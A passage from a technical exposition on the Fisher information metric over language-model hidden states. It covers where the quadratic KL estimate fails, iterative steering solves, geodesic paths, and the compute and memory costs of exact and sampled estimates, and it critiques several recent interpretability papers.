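The term with $\psi'''$ comes from the softmax. It is the third cumulant of the tokens' logit changes, which averages their cubed deviations from the mean, just as $H$ averages the squared ones. It is positive when the logits of a few unlikely tokens rise much more than the rest, and negative when they fall much more.

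The term with $f''$ comes from the curvature of the later layers. It is half the covariance between each logit's first and second derivatives along the step, taken over tokens drawn from the model's predicted distribution. If the logits that rise fastest also accelerate, the true KL divergence exceeds the metric's estimate.

Both terms change sign when the step reverses, but the quadratic form has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. In the three-token example with linear later layers, the metric estimates the KL divergence for a step of size $s$ along the first axis as $s^2$, and the softmax adds $s^3/3$. If the first coordinate is instead $\lambda_1 = 3h_1 + 3h_1^2$, the curvature adds another $2s^3$, six times the softmax term. Steps of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ then produce divergences of 0.0125 and 0.0078 nats, compared with 0.0103 and 0.0096 for linear layers. The metric's estimate is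 0.0100 in all four cases.

### The cost of a null direction

Along a null direction, $J\delta$ changes all the logits equally. Every deviation from the mean is zero, so both cubic terms vanish. This had to happen, because a cubic leading term would make the KL divergence negative for either $\delta$ or $-\delta$. What remains is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac18\, f''[\delta,\delta]^\top H\, f''[\delta,\delta] + O(\|\delta\|^5)$$

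The KL divergence therefore grows with the fourth power of the step size, or more slowly if $f''[\delta,\delta]$ also leaves the prediction unchanged.

Suppose the later layers in the three-token example give $\lambda = (3h_1 + h_2^2,\; 0)$. At $h = (0,0)$, the derivative with respect to $h_2$ is zero, so the KL divergence estimated from the metric is zero for any step along that axis. But a step of 0.5 moves $\lambda_1$ to 0.25 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.007 nats. A step of 1 produces 0.12 nats, about 17 times as much.

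Moving to $h_2 = 0.5$ along the curve $h_1 = -h_2^2/3$ keeps $\lambda$ at zero and doesn't change the prediction. The straight step leaves this curve, so it does change the prediction.

The second-order approximation can also fail after a short distance along near-null directions. If the KL divergence at distance $s$ is $\tfrac12 g s^2 + c s^4$, the two terms are equal at $s = \sqrt{g/2c}$. For the same $c$, an eigenvalue $g$ that is 100 times smaller makes this distance ten times shorter. Large steps are therefore most likely to produce far more divergence than predicted along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which matters for any method that divides by the eigenvalues of $G$.

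### Larger steps in the three-token example

When the later layers are linear, the tangent-plane formula gives the exact KL divergence for any step along the first axis. The table compares this value with the metric's second-order estimate and with an estimate that includes the cubic term. The first token's probability is one third before the step.

| Step | New probability of the first token | Metric | With cubic term | Exact KL |
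|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | 0.909 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 0.996 |
| $-1$ | 0.024 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.619 |
| $+2$ | 0.995 | 4.0 | 6.67 | 2.91 |
| $-2$ | 0.001 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

Upward steps produce a larger KL divergence than downward steps because the divergence weights each token by its old probability. Raising the first token's probability takes probability from two tokens that together held two thirds of the total, while lowering it takes probability only from the first token, which held one third.

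The close agreement at $+1$ is a coincidence, as the integral identity for the KL divergence shows. The exact divergence depends on a weighted average of the logit Fisher matrix $F_t$ along the step, with the most weight near the start, whereas the metric uses only the starting value. In this example, the divergence depends on $F_t$ only through $p_1(1-p_1)$, the variance for the first token, which starts at 0.222. During the step of $+1$, the variance rises to 0.25 at $p_1 = 1/2$ and then falls to 0.082. Its weighted average is 0.221, almost the same as the starting value. During the step of $-1$, the variance only falls, and its weighted average is 0.138. For $+2$, the weighted average is 0.161.

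Adding more Taylor terms wouldn't solve the problem, because the series for this axis converges only for steps shorter than about 1.07. At $+1$ the cubic term already makes the estimate worse.

For very large steps, the metric greatly overestimates the KL divergence. Along a given direction in $\lambda$, the divergence eventually grows at most linearly with the length of the step, whereas the quadratic form grows with its square. In a transformer with normalisation before each attention and feed-forward layer, the divergence even levels off. Each layer adds a bounded correction however long the hidden state is, so after a very large step in direction $v$, the final normalisation gives almost the same result as for $v$ alone, and lengthening the step further barely changes the prediction.

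### Unlikely tokens and flat regions

The opposite error occurs when a step raises the probability of an unlikely token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, and a step raises only the second token's logit.

| Rise in logit | New probability of the unlikely token | Metric | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
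| 7 | 0.52 | 0.024 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.050 | 3.13 |

In a two-token distribution where one token has probability 0.001, raising that token's logit until it becomes the more likely one gives a KL divergence about 30 times the metric's estimate. Lowering the logit by 5 instead gives a divergence of 0.004 nats, about a third of the estimate. For a rare token, the ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic term is about a third of the logit change, so a change of 0.3 already produces an error of roughly 10 per cent.

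If we measured only the KL divergence, this would look like a flat region with a sharp edge. Experiments on real models have found similar behaviour. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak et al., 2024) describes regions where small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, and boundaries where the output is much more sensitive. The regions became more distinct as training progressed and were more distinct in larger models. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) examines how perturbations along chosen directions change the model's next-token probabilities.

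The metric at a point well inside a flat region would be small in most directions and would not reveal the boundary. The flatness could come from the softmax, as in the table, or from the later layers, if they suppress small changes and let larger ones through. Tracking the logits during the step would distinguish these explanations. If the logits change steadily while the KL divergence stays flat, the softmax is responsible. If the differences between logits also stay flat and then jump, the later layers are responsible.

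### How far the quadratic form can be trusted

Wang and colleagues derive a step length below which the quadratic form is reliable. Let $m$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ in the subspace where they solve for a step. Let $C$ be a constant such that the error is at most $C\|\delta\|^3$ for all steps shorter than some reference length $r_0$. The quadratic term is at least $\tfrac12 m\|\delta\|^2$, so the error is at most a fraction $\eta$ of it whenever

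$$\|\delta\| \le r_{\mathrm{KL}} = \min\left\{r_0,\; \frac{\eta\, m}{2C}\right\}$$

This guarantee is very conservative because it combines the smallest curvature in any direction with the largest error in any direction. In the three-token example with linear layers, $m$ is about 0.0017, from the low-curvature direction, and $C$ is at least one third, from the high-curvature direction. For an error of at most 10 per cent, the guaranteed radius is therefore no more than 0.00025. But a step of 0.25 either way along the first axis, a thousand times as long, also has an error below 10 per cent.

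A steering step must change a concept score by a chosen amount $\rho$, and at a middle layer that score is also a curved function of the hidden state. Wang and colleagues note that this curvature limits the step to a second radius, and that the smaller of the two radii applies.

They then tested steps far outside the KL radius in a synthetic softmax model, where they could compute $G$, the radius and the KL-minimising direction exactly. They used 300 cases for each of three model sizes and set $\rho$ to 0.1. The table gives medians. The last column is the KL divergence of a step chosen with the Euclidean metric divided by that of a step chosen with $G$.

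| Model | Step length divided by $r_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Cosine with the exact direction | Euclidean KL divided by Fisher KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 | 2.39 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 | 1.80 |

The cosines support the direction that the metric gives, but they don't measure the accuracy of its KL estimate, because a cosine doesn't depend on the length of the step or its predicted KL. If the metric overestimated the KL in every direction by a third, it would still give the same direction.

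There is also a mathematical reason why the direction is more reliable than the predicted KL divergence. The exact minimiser has the form $\rho a + \rho^2 b + \dots$, where the metric determines $a$ and the higher-order terms determine $b$. The angle between the metric's step and the exact one therefore shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, as does the relative error in the predicted KL divergence. But near a minimum, a small error in direction increases the KL divergence only to second order, so the relative excess over the minimum shrinks in proportion to $\rho^2$.

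Even for the direction, the study is weaker evidence than the multiples of the radius suggest. The radius can be a thousand times too small, as the three-token example shows, so a step 1,183 times the radius isn't necessarily large. The concept change may also have been small. If the score is the log-odds of the concept, a change of 0.1 raises the odds by about 10 per cent. By comparison, moving a concept's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the range of targets in the paper's steering experiments, changes the log-odds by about 3.

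Two steps with a high cosine can also differ greatly in size under the metric. Wang and colleagues make this point in another appendix, where they argue that errors should be weighted by the eigenvalues of $G$. A cosine of 0.997 is an angle of about 4.4 degrees. In the three-token example, take the smallest step under the metric that moves the second coordinate by a given amount. Tilting it by 4.4 degrees towards the first axis, while keeping its second coordinate fixed, makes it about eight times as large under the metric. The lower KL divergences in the last column are therefore better evidence than the cosines.

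The study is weak evidence about transformers. Wang and colleagues describe the model only as a synthetic softmax model, and an experiment on a softmax alone tests only the error caused by changes in the output Fisher matrix. In a transformer, normalisation, attention and feed-forward layers all contribute to the curvature term, and their effects accumulate over many layers. The paper's experiments on real models compare steering methods with one another but do not compare predicted and measured KL divergence. A direct test would increase the step size in a trained model up to the sizes used in steering, and compare the step given by the metric with one found by direct optimisation.

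### Solving again along the way

Large changes can be handled by taking many small steps and recomputing the metric after each. This works surprisingly well at the output of the network. Suppose the aim is to raise a concept score $\beta^\top\lambda$ by a given amount with the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. Each small step moves $\lambda$ by a multiple of $H^{-1}\beta$, with $H$ computed at the current point. The average unembedding row $\bar w$ changes by $H$ times the step, which is a multiple of $\beta$, so its total change is also a multiple of $\beta$, however long the path.

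At the exact minimum, the Lagrange multiplier condition requires the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to $\lambda$ to be parallel to $\beta$. This gradient is $\bar w - \bar w_0$, where $\bar w_0$ is the average row for the original prediction. A path of infinitely small steps also keeps $\bar w - \bar w_0$ parallel to $\beta$. Because the KL divergence is convex in $\lambda$, the path ends at the global minimum, even though each step uses only the local metric.

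For example, suppose three tokens are equally likely and we want to raise the log-odds of the first against the third by 3, working directly on $\lambda$. A Euclidean step changes only the first coordinate and produces a KL divergence of 0.996 nats from the original distribution. Solving once with $H$ gives the step $(3,\,1.5)$, whose divergence is 0.643 nats, compared with the metric's estimate of 0.75. Solving repeatedly leads to about $(3,\,2.36)$, with a divergence of 0.570 nats. This path keeps the second token's probability at one third throughout and transfers probability only from the third token to the first.

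At a middle layer, the same result holds if the Jacobian stays invertible, because only the coordinates of the path change. In a transformer, the result can only hold approximately, because the final normalisation removes at least one direction, the ridge alters every solution, and the steps have finite length. Wang and colleagues also fix the share of each step that points along the gradient of the concept score, so their steps don't follow the solved direction exactly.

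They take 30 steps. In GPT-2 Small, they recompute everything after each one. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, they compute the Jacobian's action once, at the original hidden state, and keep it fixed in the metric:

$$G_t = J_0^\top H_t J_0$$

$J_0$ is the Jacobian at the start and $H_t$ is the output Fisher matrix after $t$ steps. Wang and colleagues update $H_t$ and the gradient of the concept score at every step but keep $J_0$ fixed. They report that recomputing the Jacobian each time took about 30 times more computation and was less accurate.

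The extra computation is roughly what one would expect from repeating the main calculation at each of 30 steps. The loss of accuracy is more surprising. The paper's explanation is that each new estimate added more error than the outdated Jacobian did. This is plausible because the estimate relies on random test vectors, and errors that differ from step to step could make the path wander. But the paper gives no figures for the comparison. The result also doesn't show that the Jacobian stays nearly constant, since a more precise estimate might still have worked better than the frozen one.

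A frozen Jacobian can fail in directions that are null at the starting point but not later. In the example with $\lambda_1 = 3h_1 + h_2^2$, the column of $J_0$ for $h_2$ is zero, so $G_t$ assigns zero length to movement along $h_2$ at every later step, whatever happens to $H_t$. Once $h_2$ is nonzero, however, the updated gradient of a score based on $\lambda_1$ has a component along $h_2$. Moving along $h_2$ then appears to raise the score without adding to the measured distance. Solving only within the leading directions of the original metric, as Wang and colleagues do, prevents this, but it also excludes any direction that becomes important later.

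Even averaging an up-to-date $G$ along a straight path doesn't give the exact KL divergence. For a straight step in the hidden state, the identity analogous to the one for logits is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\left(\delta^\top G_t\,\delta + (\bar w_t - \bar w_0)^\top f''_t[\delta,\delta]\right)dt$$

where $G_t$ now uses the current Jacobian, and the subscript $t$ marks quantities at a fraction $t$ of the way along the step. The second term corrects for the curvature of the later layers. For the step of 0.5 along $h_2$, the part with $G_t$ contributes 0.0048 nats and the curvature correction 0.0024. Together they give the exact cost of about 0.007.

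### Path lengths and geodesics

A Riemannian metric gives finite distances by adding up the lengths of small steps. The length of a path $\pi(t)$ is

$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top G(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi(t)}\;dt$$

Over short distances, a geodesic is a shortest path between two points. Where $G$ has null directions, geodesics aren't unique, because a path can detour through states with the same prediction without getting longer.

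Half the squared length is close to the KL divergence for short paths, but the two differ over longer distances. In the three-token example, the steps of $+1$ and $-1$ along the first axis have lengths of 1.30 and 0.92. Half their squares are 0.84 and 0.42, while the KL divergences are 0.996 and 0.619. In the positive direction along that axis, the length never exceeds 1.91, but the KL divergence grows without limit. Following a geodesic therefore doesn't minimise the KL divergence from the starting prediction.

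Geodesics may also pass through predictions that the model would rarely make on its own. Suppose a model's answer is almost certainly Monday at one end of a path and almost certainly Thursday at the other. If the path can pass through any distribution, the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao metric goes through mixtures of the two answers. It gives no extra probability to Tuesday or Wednesday, because the metric doesn't depend on the order of the days.

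Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied paths of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions with ordered answers, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They compared straight paths between the average hidden states for two answers with curved paths through the average states for the answers in between. They replaced the hidden state at layer 28 with each of 50 points along a path and averaged the resulting predictions over 16 prompts.

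On the curved paths, probability moved smoothly from each answer to the next. On the straight paths, it often jumped between answers that weren't adjacent, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. These jumps are another case where a finite step behaves very differently from its beginning. Predictions on the straight paths also strayed about 2.8 times as far, on average, from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

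They then chose a path along the curve of normal predictions and used L-BFGS, a numerical optimisation method, to find hidden states that would produce it. They call the path through these hidden states a pullback path. The table shows how well the pullback paths and the straight paths matched the curved paths through the average hidden states, measured by $R^2$, and the distances from normal outputs.

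| Task | Distance from normal outputs, curved path | Distance, straight path | $R^2$, pullback path | $R^2$, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The pullback paths are closer to the natural hidden states on every task, though by a much smaller margin for ages. The method of comparison probably favours agreement. Wurgaft and colleagues searched only 32 dimensions, taken from the subspace in which they had fitted the curve of hidden states. They also calculated $R^2$ only in directions in which the curved path varies, so departures in other directions don't affect the score.

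In the weekday search, the researchers track eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for everything else. Because these sum to one, only seven can vary independently. To first order, this leaves at least 25 of the 32 dimensions undetermined, so the path that the optimiser finds may depend on where it starts.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as geodesics under different metrics. For the pullback paths, the metric is

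$$G_F = J_F^\top\, g_y\, J_F + \epsilon I$$

where $J_F$ is the Jacobian from hidden states to predictions, $g_y$ is a metric on the curve of normal predictions, and $\epsilon I$ is a small Euclidean term that gives null directions a positive length. This resembles $G$, but restricting $g_y$ to that curve makes an important difference. The restriction is what forces a path from Monday to Thursday to go through Tuesday and Wednesday. The Fisher metric on the full set of next-token distributions contains no such preference, so recomputing $G$ more often or more accurately wouldn't supply it.

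## Computing with the metric at vocabulary scale

Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its logit Fisher matrix $F$ has over 16 billion entries. A program can multiply a vector by $F$ using only the probabilities $p$, so it never has to store the matrix. Most of the computing time goes into the later layers, and the number of passes through them depends on the width of the hidden state, not on the size of the vocabulary.

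### What takes up memory

The table gives the size of each matrix for $V = 128{,}256$ and $d = 4{,}096$ in single precision (four bytes per number).

| Matrix | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | $V^2$, 16.4 billion | 66 GB |
| $WJ$, the Jacobian from $h$ to the logits | $Vd$, 525 million | 2.1 GB |
| $J$, $H$ or $G$ | $d^2$, 16.8 million | 67 MB each |

$F$ is a diagonal matrix minus the outer product of $p$ with itself, so its product with a vector $u$ is

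$$Fu = p \odot u - p\,(p^\top u)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This takes about $4V$ operations, or half a million here, and the vectors take up half a megabyte each.

Subtracting the average $p^\top u$ from every entry of $u$ before multiplying by $p$ reduces rounding error without changing the result in exact arithmetic. Suppose two equally likely tokens have logit changes of 100.1 and 99.9, so the variance is 0.01. Computing it as the average square minus the squared average means subtracting 10,000 from 10,000.01, and single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, a tenth of the answer. Subtracting the average first leaves 0.1 and $-0.1$, whose squares can be averaged with much less rounding error. Mudarisov and colleagues subtract the unweighted mean logit before differentiating, which also removes most of a large common shift.

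The Jacobian between all positions in a text is hard to fit in memory, even for a small model. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders in small language models, puts its size at about 2.25 TB for a single module of GPT-2 Small at 1,024 positions. A $768 \times 768$ matrix, which takes 2.4 MB, is enough to relate a change at one position to the prediction at that same position.

### One product in three stages

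Many calculations need only the product of $G$ with a few vectors. Written out, it is

$$Gv = J^\top W^\top \big(F\,(W J v)\big)$$

and one evaluates it from the inside out. A forward product through the later layers and the unembedding gives $u = WJv$, the rate at which each logit changes along $v$. The Fisher step turns $u$ into $Fu$, the rate at which each probability changes. A backward product then carries $Fu$ back through the same layers to the hidden state. Nothing in this calculation is larger than a vector of $V$ numbers, apart from the model itself and the intermediate values it saves for the backward product.

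In the three-token example with linear later layers, take $v = (1, 0)$. The forward product gives logit changes of $(3, 0, 0)$, whose average is 1. The Fisher step gives $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$, and then multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $(2, -\tfrac1{30})$, the first column of $G$.

Mudarisov and colleagues compute their products this way, and Wang and colleagues use a close variant for the 8B models. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also applies the method to predictions at later positions, keeping the tokens in between as they are in the observed text. Its "capacity" of a direction $v$ is the standard deviation of the logit changes $u$ under the current prediction, which is $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$. Computing it needs no backward product, because the variance of $u$ is already $v^\top G v$.

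The saved intermediate values can take a lot of memory if the program reruns a long text. Mudarisov and colleagues suggest checkpointing, which saves only some of these values and recomputes the rest during the backward product. The program also has to repeat the calculation at every new hidden state, because the Jacobian changes with the state.

### Forward products in low precision

Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes $Jv$ by carrying a derivative alongside every value as the model runs. It applies the exact derivative rule of each operation, so there is no step size to choose. However, fast implementations use fused kernels, which combine several operations into one GPU program and often lack a forward-mode rule. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore switch to the slower "eager" attention, which runs each operation separately.

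Wang and colleagues keep the fused kernels and run the later layers twice, on either side of the hidden state:

$$Jv \approx \frac{f(h + \varepsilon v) - f(h - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-4}$$

This central finite difference has two sources of error, and a smaller step $\varepsilon$ reduces one but increases the other. The nonlinearity of $f$ contributes an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Rounding contributes an error proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the result by a small one.

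The table shows both for $e^x$ at $x = 0$, where the true derivative is 1. The last column gives the estimate after rounding the two function values to bfloat16.

| $\varepsilon$ | Error from curvature | Largest rounding error, single precision | Estimate in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.977 |
| $10^{-2}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.977 |
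| $10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0 |
| $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0 |

For the two smallest steps, both values round to 1 in bfloat16, and the estimated derivative is zero. In single precision, the best step is around 0.005, and rounding error already dominates at $10^{-4}$.

This is worse for a hidden state, because a step of fixed length is spread over thousands of entries. If $v$ is a unit vector with 4,096 entries, a typical entry is $1/64$, and a step of $10^{-4}$ changes each entry of $h$ by about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. If an entry of $h$ has size 1, bfloat16 rounds that change away. Single precision keeps it, but rounding can distort it by up to 4 per cent before the later layers run. These errors vary in sign from entry to entry, so they partly cancel in the output.

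The finite-difference method therefore depends on running the later layers in single precision. Wang and colleagues give 48 GB of memory as the practical minimum for their 8B experiments, which is consistent with this, since the weights of an 8B model take about 32 GB in single precision and 16 GB in bfloat16.

They call the finite difference numerically stable and note that repeating it gives the same result to machine precision. Repeatability is a weak test, since a calculation that always rounds to zero is also repeatable. Comparing a few products with forward-mode results, or with the same differences at $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, would be more informative. Forward mode also has rounding errors in bfloat16, but it doesn't amplify them by subtracting two nearly equal outputs and dividing by $\varepsilon$.

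### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Wang and colleagues also shorten the Fisher step. For the 8B models they keep the $K = 1{,}000$ most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and use the covariance of those tokens' unembedding rows in place of $H$:

$$H_K = \sum_{i \in S} \tilde p_i\,(w_i - \bar w_S)(w_i - \bar w_S)^\top$$

$S$ is the set of kept tokens, $\tilde p_i$ are their rescaled probabilities, and $\bar w_S$ is the average row weighted by those probabilities. Multiplying a vector by $H_K$ takes on the order of $Kd$ operations instead of $Vd$.

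$H_K$ is a covariance of $K$ points, so its rank is at most $K - 1$. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, at least 3,097 directions become exactly null, although nearly all of them have a small positive eigenvalue in the true metric. This does not harm a method that keeps only 50 directions, but it would distort any study of the near-null directions.

Truncation can also lower the eigenvalues that remain. The usual justification for it is that the kept tokens hold nearly all the probability, but the metric depends on variance, and when one token is very likely, much of the variance comes from the unlikely ones. In the earlier vocabulary of 1,001 tokens, one token has probability 0.99 and each of the others has 0.00001. The metric is again the logit Fisher matrix itself. The 100 most probable tokens hold 99.1 per cent of the probability, but keeping only those and renormalising reduces the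 trace from 0.0199 to 0.0020, a fall of 90 per cent.

Wang and colleagues say that 1,000 tokens carry almost all of the metric's mass in their experiments and that the spectrum is stable when $K$ changes. This is plausible for their contexts, where three verb forms share most of the probability and it can shift between them. The assumption is less safe for ordinary text, where one token often has nearly all the probability.

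The paper describes its GPT-2 Small calculation as exact, but only the Jacobian is strictly exact, because the listed settings include a cutoff for this model too, at 5,000 of 50,257 tokens. Since 5,000 is far more than the hidden state's 768 dimensions, the cutoff doesn't limit the metric's rank, and it probably has little effect on the spectra.

### Where the time goes

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights, and processing one position takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. A pass through 16 layers therefore takes about $7 \times 10^9$ operations. The unembedding adds about $10^9$ in each direction. The 1,000-token cutoff removes almost all of the unembedding work, which saves only about an eighth of the operations in a product $Gv$, and less if the forward product uses finite differences.

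To get the exact $G$ one needs the whole Jacobian $J$. Each forward product gives one column of it and each backward product gives one row, so either way the calculation takes $d = 4{,}096$ passes, whatever the size of the vocabulary. That comes to

$$4{,}096 \times 7 \times 10^9 \approx 3 \times 10^{13}$$

operations. Forming $H$ from all 128,256 tokens takes another $4 \times 10^{12}$, and multiplying the three matrices together takes less than a tenth of that. The total is about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$, of which the vocabulary accounts for roughly 13 per cent.

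This count assumes that only one position changes and that the program has cached the attention keys and values of the earlier positions. The cache stays valid for the next-token prediction because a change at one position doesn't affect the positions before it. The 4,096 products can then run as one batch, which takes about as much arithmetic as running a 4,096-token prompt through the same 16 layers, a routine workload for language models.

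Mudarisov and colleagues turn the cache off because they study changes to the states at all positions up to the target. Without the cache, the whole text must be rerun, which multiplies the work by the text's length. The table shows the difference for a text of 512 tokens, assuming a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. Single precision would typically be several times slower.

| Calculation | Operations | Time |
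|---|---|---|
| $G$ once, earlier positions cached | $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.3 seconds |
| $G$ at each of 30 steps, cached | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 10 seconds |
| $G$ once, rerunning the text | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 2.4 minutes |
| $G$ at each of 30 steps, rerunning the text | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 73 minutes |

Wang and colleagues write that forming $G$ for an 8B model "exceeds practical memory and time budgets by orders of magnitude". The memory claim is wrong for $G$ itself, which takes 67 MB. Even the full $F$ would take 66 GB, which would fit on the 80 GB card they used, though without leaving room for the model. Only a Jacobian between all positions would exceed the memory by orders of magnitude, and their method doesn't use one.

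The claim about time holds under the assumptions in the last row. At 73 minutes each, the paper's 450 Llama-3-8B cases would take about 550 GPU-hours, not counting the line search that sets the step size. Running the 4,096 products one at a time would also slow the computation, because each pass reads 3.5 billion weights from memory to process a single position. With caching and batching, however, the exact metric at one hidden state is quite practical to compute.

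The paper's approximation takes 140 products with $G$, each of which needs two forward passes for the finite difference and one backward pass, for a total of 420 passes. The paper's estimate is roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents, which seems to leave out the backward passes. The exact Jacobian needs no finite differences but takes 4,096 backward passes, about ten times as many passes as the approximation it would replace.

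Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, the largest of which were Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used code and texts in several languages, and differentiated backwards from the last layer to the middle one, with single-precision weights and eager attention. They kept only the 100 largest singular values of each matrix because the rest might be noisy, so an exact method doesn't remove the numerical limits on the smallest eigenvalues.

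Fernando and Guitchounts also computed exact single-layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B in single precision, but they needed less compute because they treated each state as a lone token.

Avoiding the exact metric may still be sensible when steering thousands of texts, but an exact calculation on a few dozen contexts would show how much of the trace the 50-direction approximation misses.

### Published running costs

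Two papers give total GPU time. The last column divides this by the number of cases or texts.

| Source | Model | Cases or texts | GPU-hours | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 600 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 450 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 900 | 30.8 | 2.1 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
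| Mudarisov and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 32 | 6.0 | 11 |

GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the table, took more than twice as long per case as Llama-3-8B. Its Jacobian is recomputed at each of the 30 steps, which takes at least $30 \times 768$, or about 23,000, passes per steering run. The larger models use a frozen Jacobian and need around 480 passes, counting the initial approximation and about two further passes per step. Wang and colleagues report times for whole steering cases, not for the metric alone. If the initial approximation had taken all 10.8 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B, replacing it with an exact Jacobian would have raised the total to about 105 GPU-hours.

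Mudarisov and colleagues report approximate times that cover all their geometric measurements at selected layers, on 512-token texts. These times are longer per text partly because each product runs through the whole text. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements take more computation than collecting activation norms or attention weights, which needs only an ordinary forward pass.

*Jacobian Scopes* reports that on an Nvidia RTX A4000, a workstation card, the forward pass for a short translation prompt took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. The backward pass is fast because it computes gradients only for the input embeddings, not for the model's weights. At that speed, the 3,072 backward passes needed for a hidden state as wide as Llama-3.2-3B's would take 83 seconds without batching.

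### What each task costs

The number of passes depends on what one wants to know about $G$. The operation counts in the table are for the Llama-3-8B example with 16 layers left and earlier positions cached, using forward-mode differentiation and the full vocabulary.

| Task | Passes through the later layers | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One quadratic form $v^\top G v$ | 1 forward | $8 \times 10^9$ |
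| One product $Gv$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Trace, estimated from 100 random vectors | 100 forward | $8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Top 50 directions, by randomised decomposition | 140 forward, 140 backward | $2.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Exact trace | 4,096 forward or backward | $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Full matrix | 4,096 forward or backward | $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ |

Central finite differences double the number of forward passes. The exact trace takes as much computation as the full matrix because it requires the squared length of a step along every coordinate.

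Backward passes have an advantage for comparing many positions. As *Jacobian Scopes* points out, a single backward pass from one direction in the final representation gives that direction's sensitivity to every input token. Using $r$ directions takes $r$ passes, however long the text is, although each pass must run through all the positions.

For methods that repeatedly solve equations with $G$, the number of multiplications by $G$ matters most. *FRInGe* (2026), an attribution method for classifiers, multiplies by the metric in three stages without storing it. According to its appendix, the repeated differentiation accounts for much of the computational load, more than matrix storage alone.

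Forming $G$ takes less computation overall once enough products are needed at the same hidden state. With $G$ in memory, multiplying it by a vector takes about $3 \times 10^7$ operations, roughly 500 times fewer than running the later layers forwards and backwards. In the Llama-3-8B example, forming $G$ saves computation after about 2,000 products.

*Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for image and data decoders. The inner product of two steps under its pullback metric can be computed with forward products alone, but this took too much computation for anything beyond toy networks. The researchers instead built the full Jacobian at each point by finite differences and reused it for every inner product there. This works well when the latent code has few dimensions, because the Jacobian has one column per dimension. For a hidden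 state with 4,096 dimensions, building the Jacobian makes sense only if many more inner products are needed at the same point.

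## Estimating the metric by sampling tokens and random probes

Computing $G$ exactly for Llama-3-8B takes 4,096 passes through the later layers at every hidden state. Many uses need only the trace, diagonal or leading directions of $G$, which random sampling can estimate with far fewer passes. In this section, relative error means the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated runs, divided by the true value. Averaging $m$ independent draws divides this error by $\sqrt m$.

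### Sampling tokens

The metric is the average outer product of the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with itself, over tokens $y$ drawn from the prediction. The simplest estimator replaces that average with a sample:

1. Run the model once and record the prediction $p$.
2. Draw a token $y$ from $p$.
3. Backpropagate $\log p(y)$ to the hidden state, which gives $g_y = J^\top(w_y - \bar w)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ gradients, and average the products $g_y g_y^\top$.

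Each draw takes one backward pass, and the result is unbiased: its average over repeated runs is $G$. The average of $\|g_y\|^2$ estimates the trace, with relative variance

$$\frac1m\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\|g_y\|^4}{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2} - 1\right)$$

This can be very large when the model is confident, because the gradient is small for the likely token and large for the unlikely ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and measure gradients in units of the length of $J^\top(w_1 - w_2)$. The squared gradient is 0.0001 for the first token and 0.9801 for the second, and the trace is 0.0099. The formula gives a relative error of 98 per cent for 100 sampled tokens.

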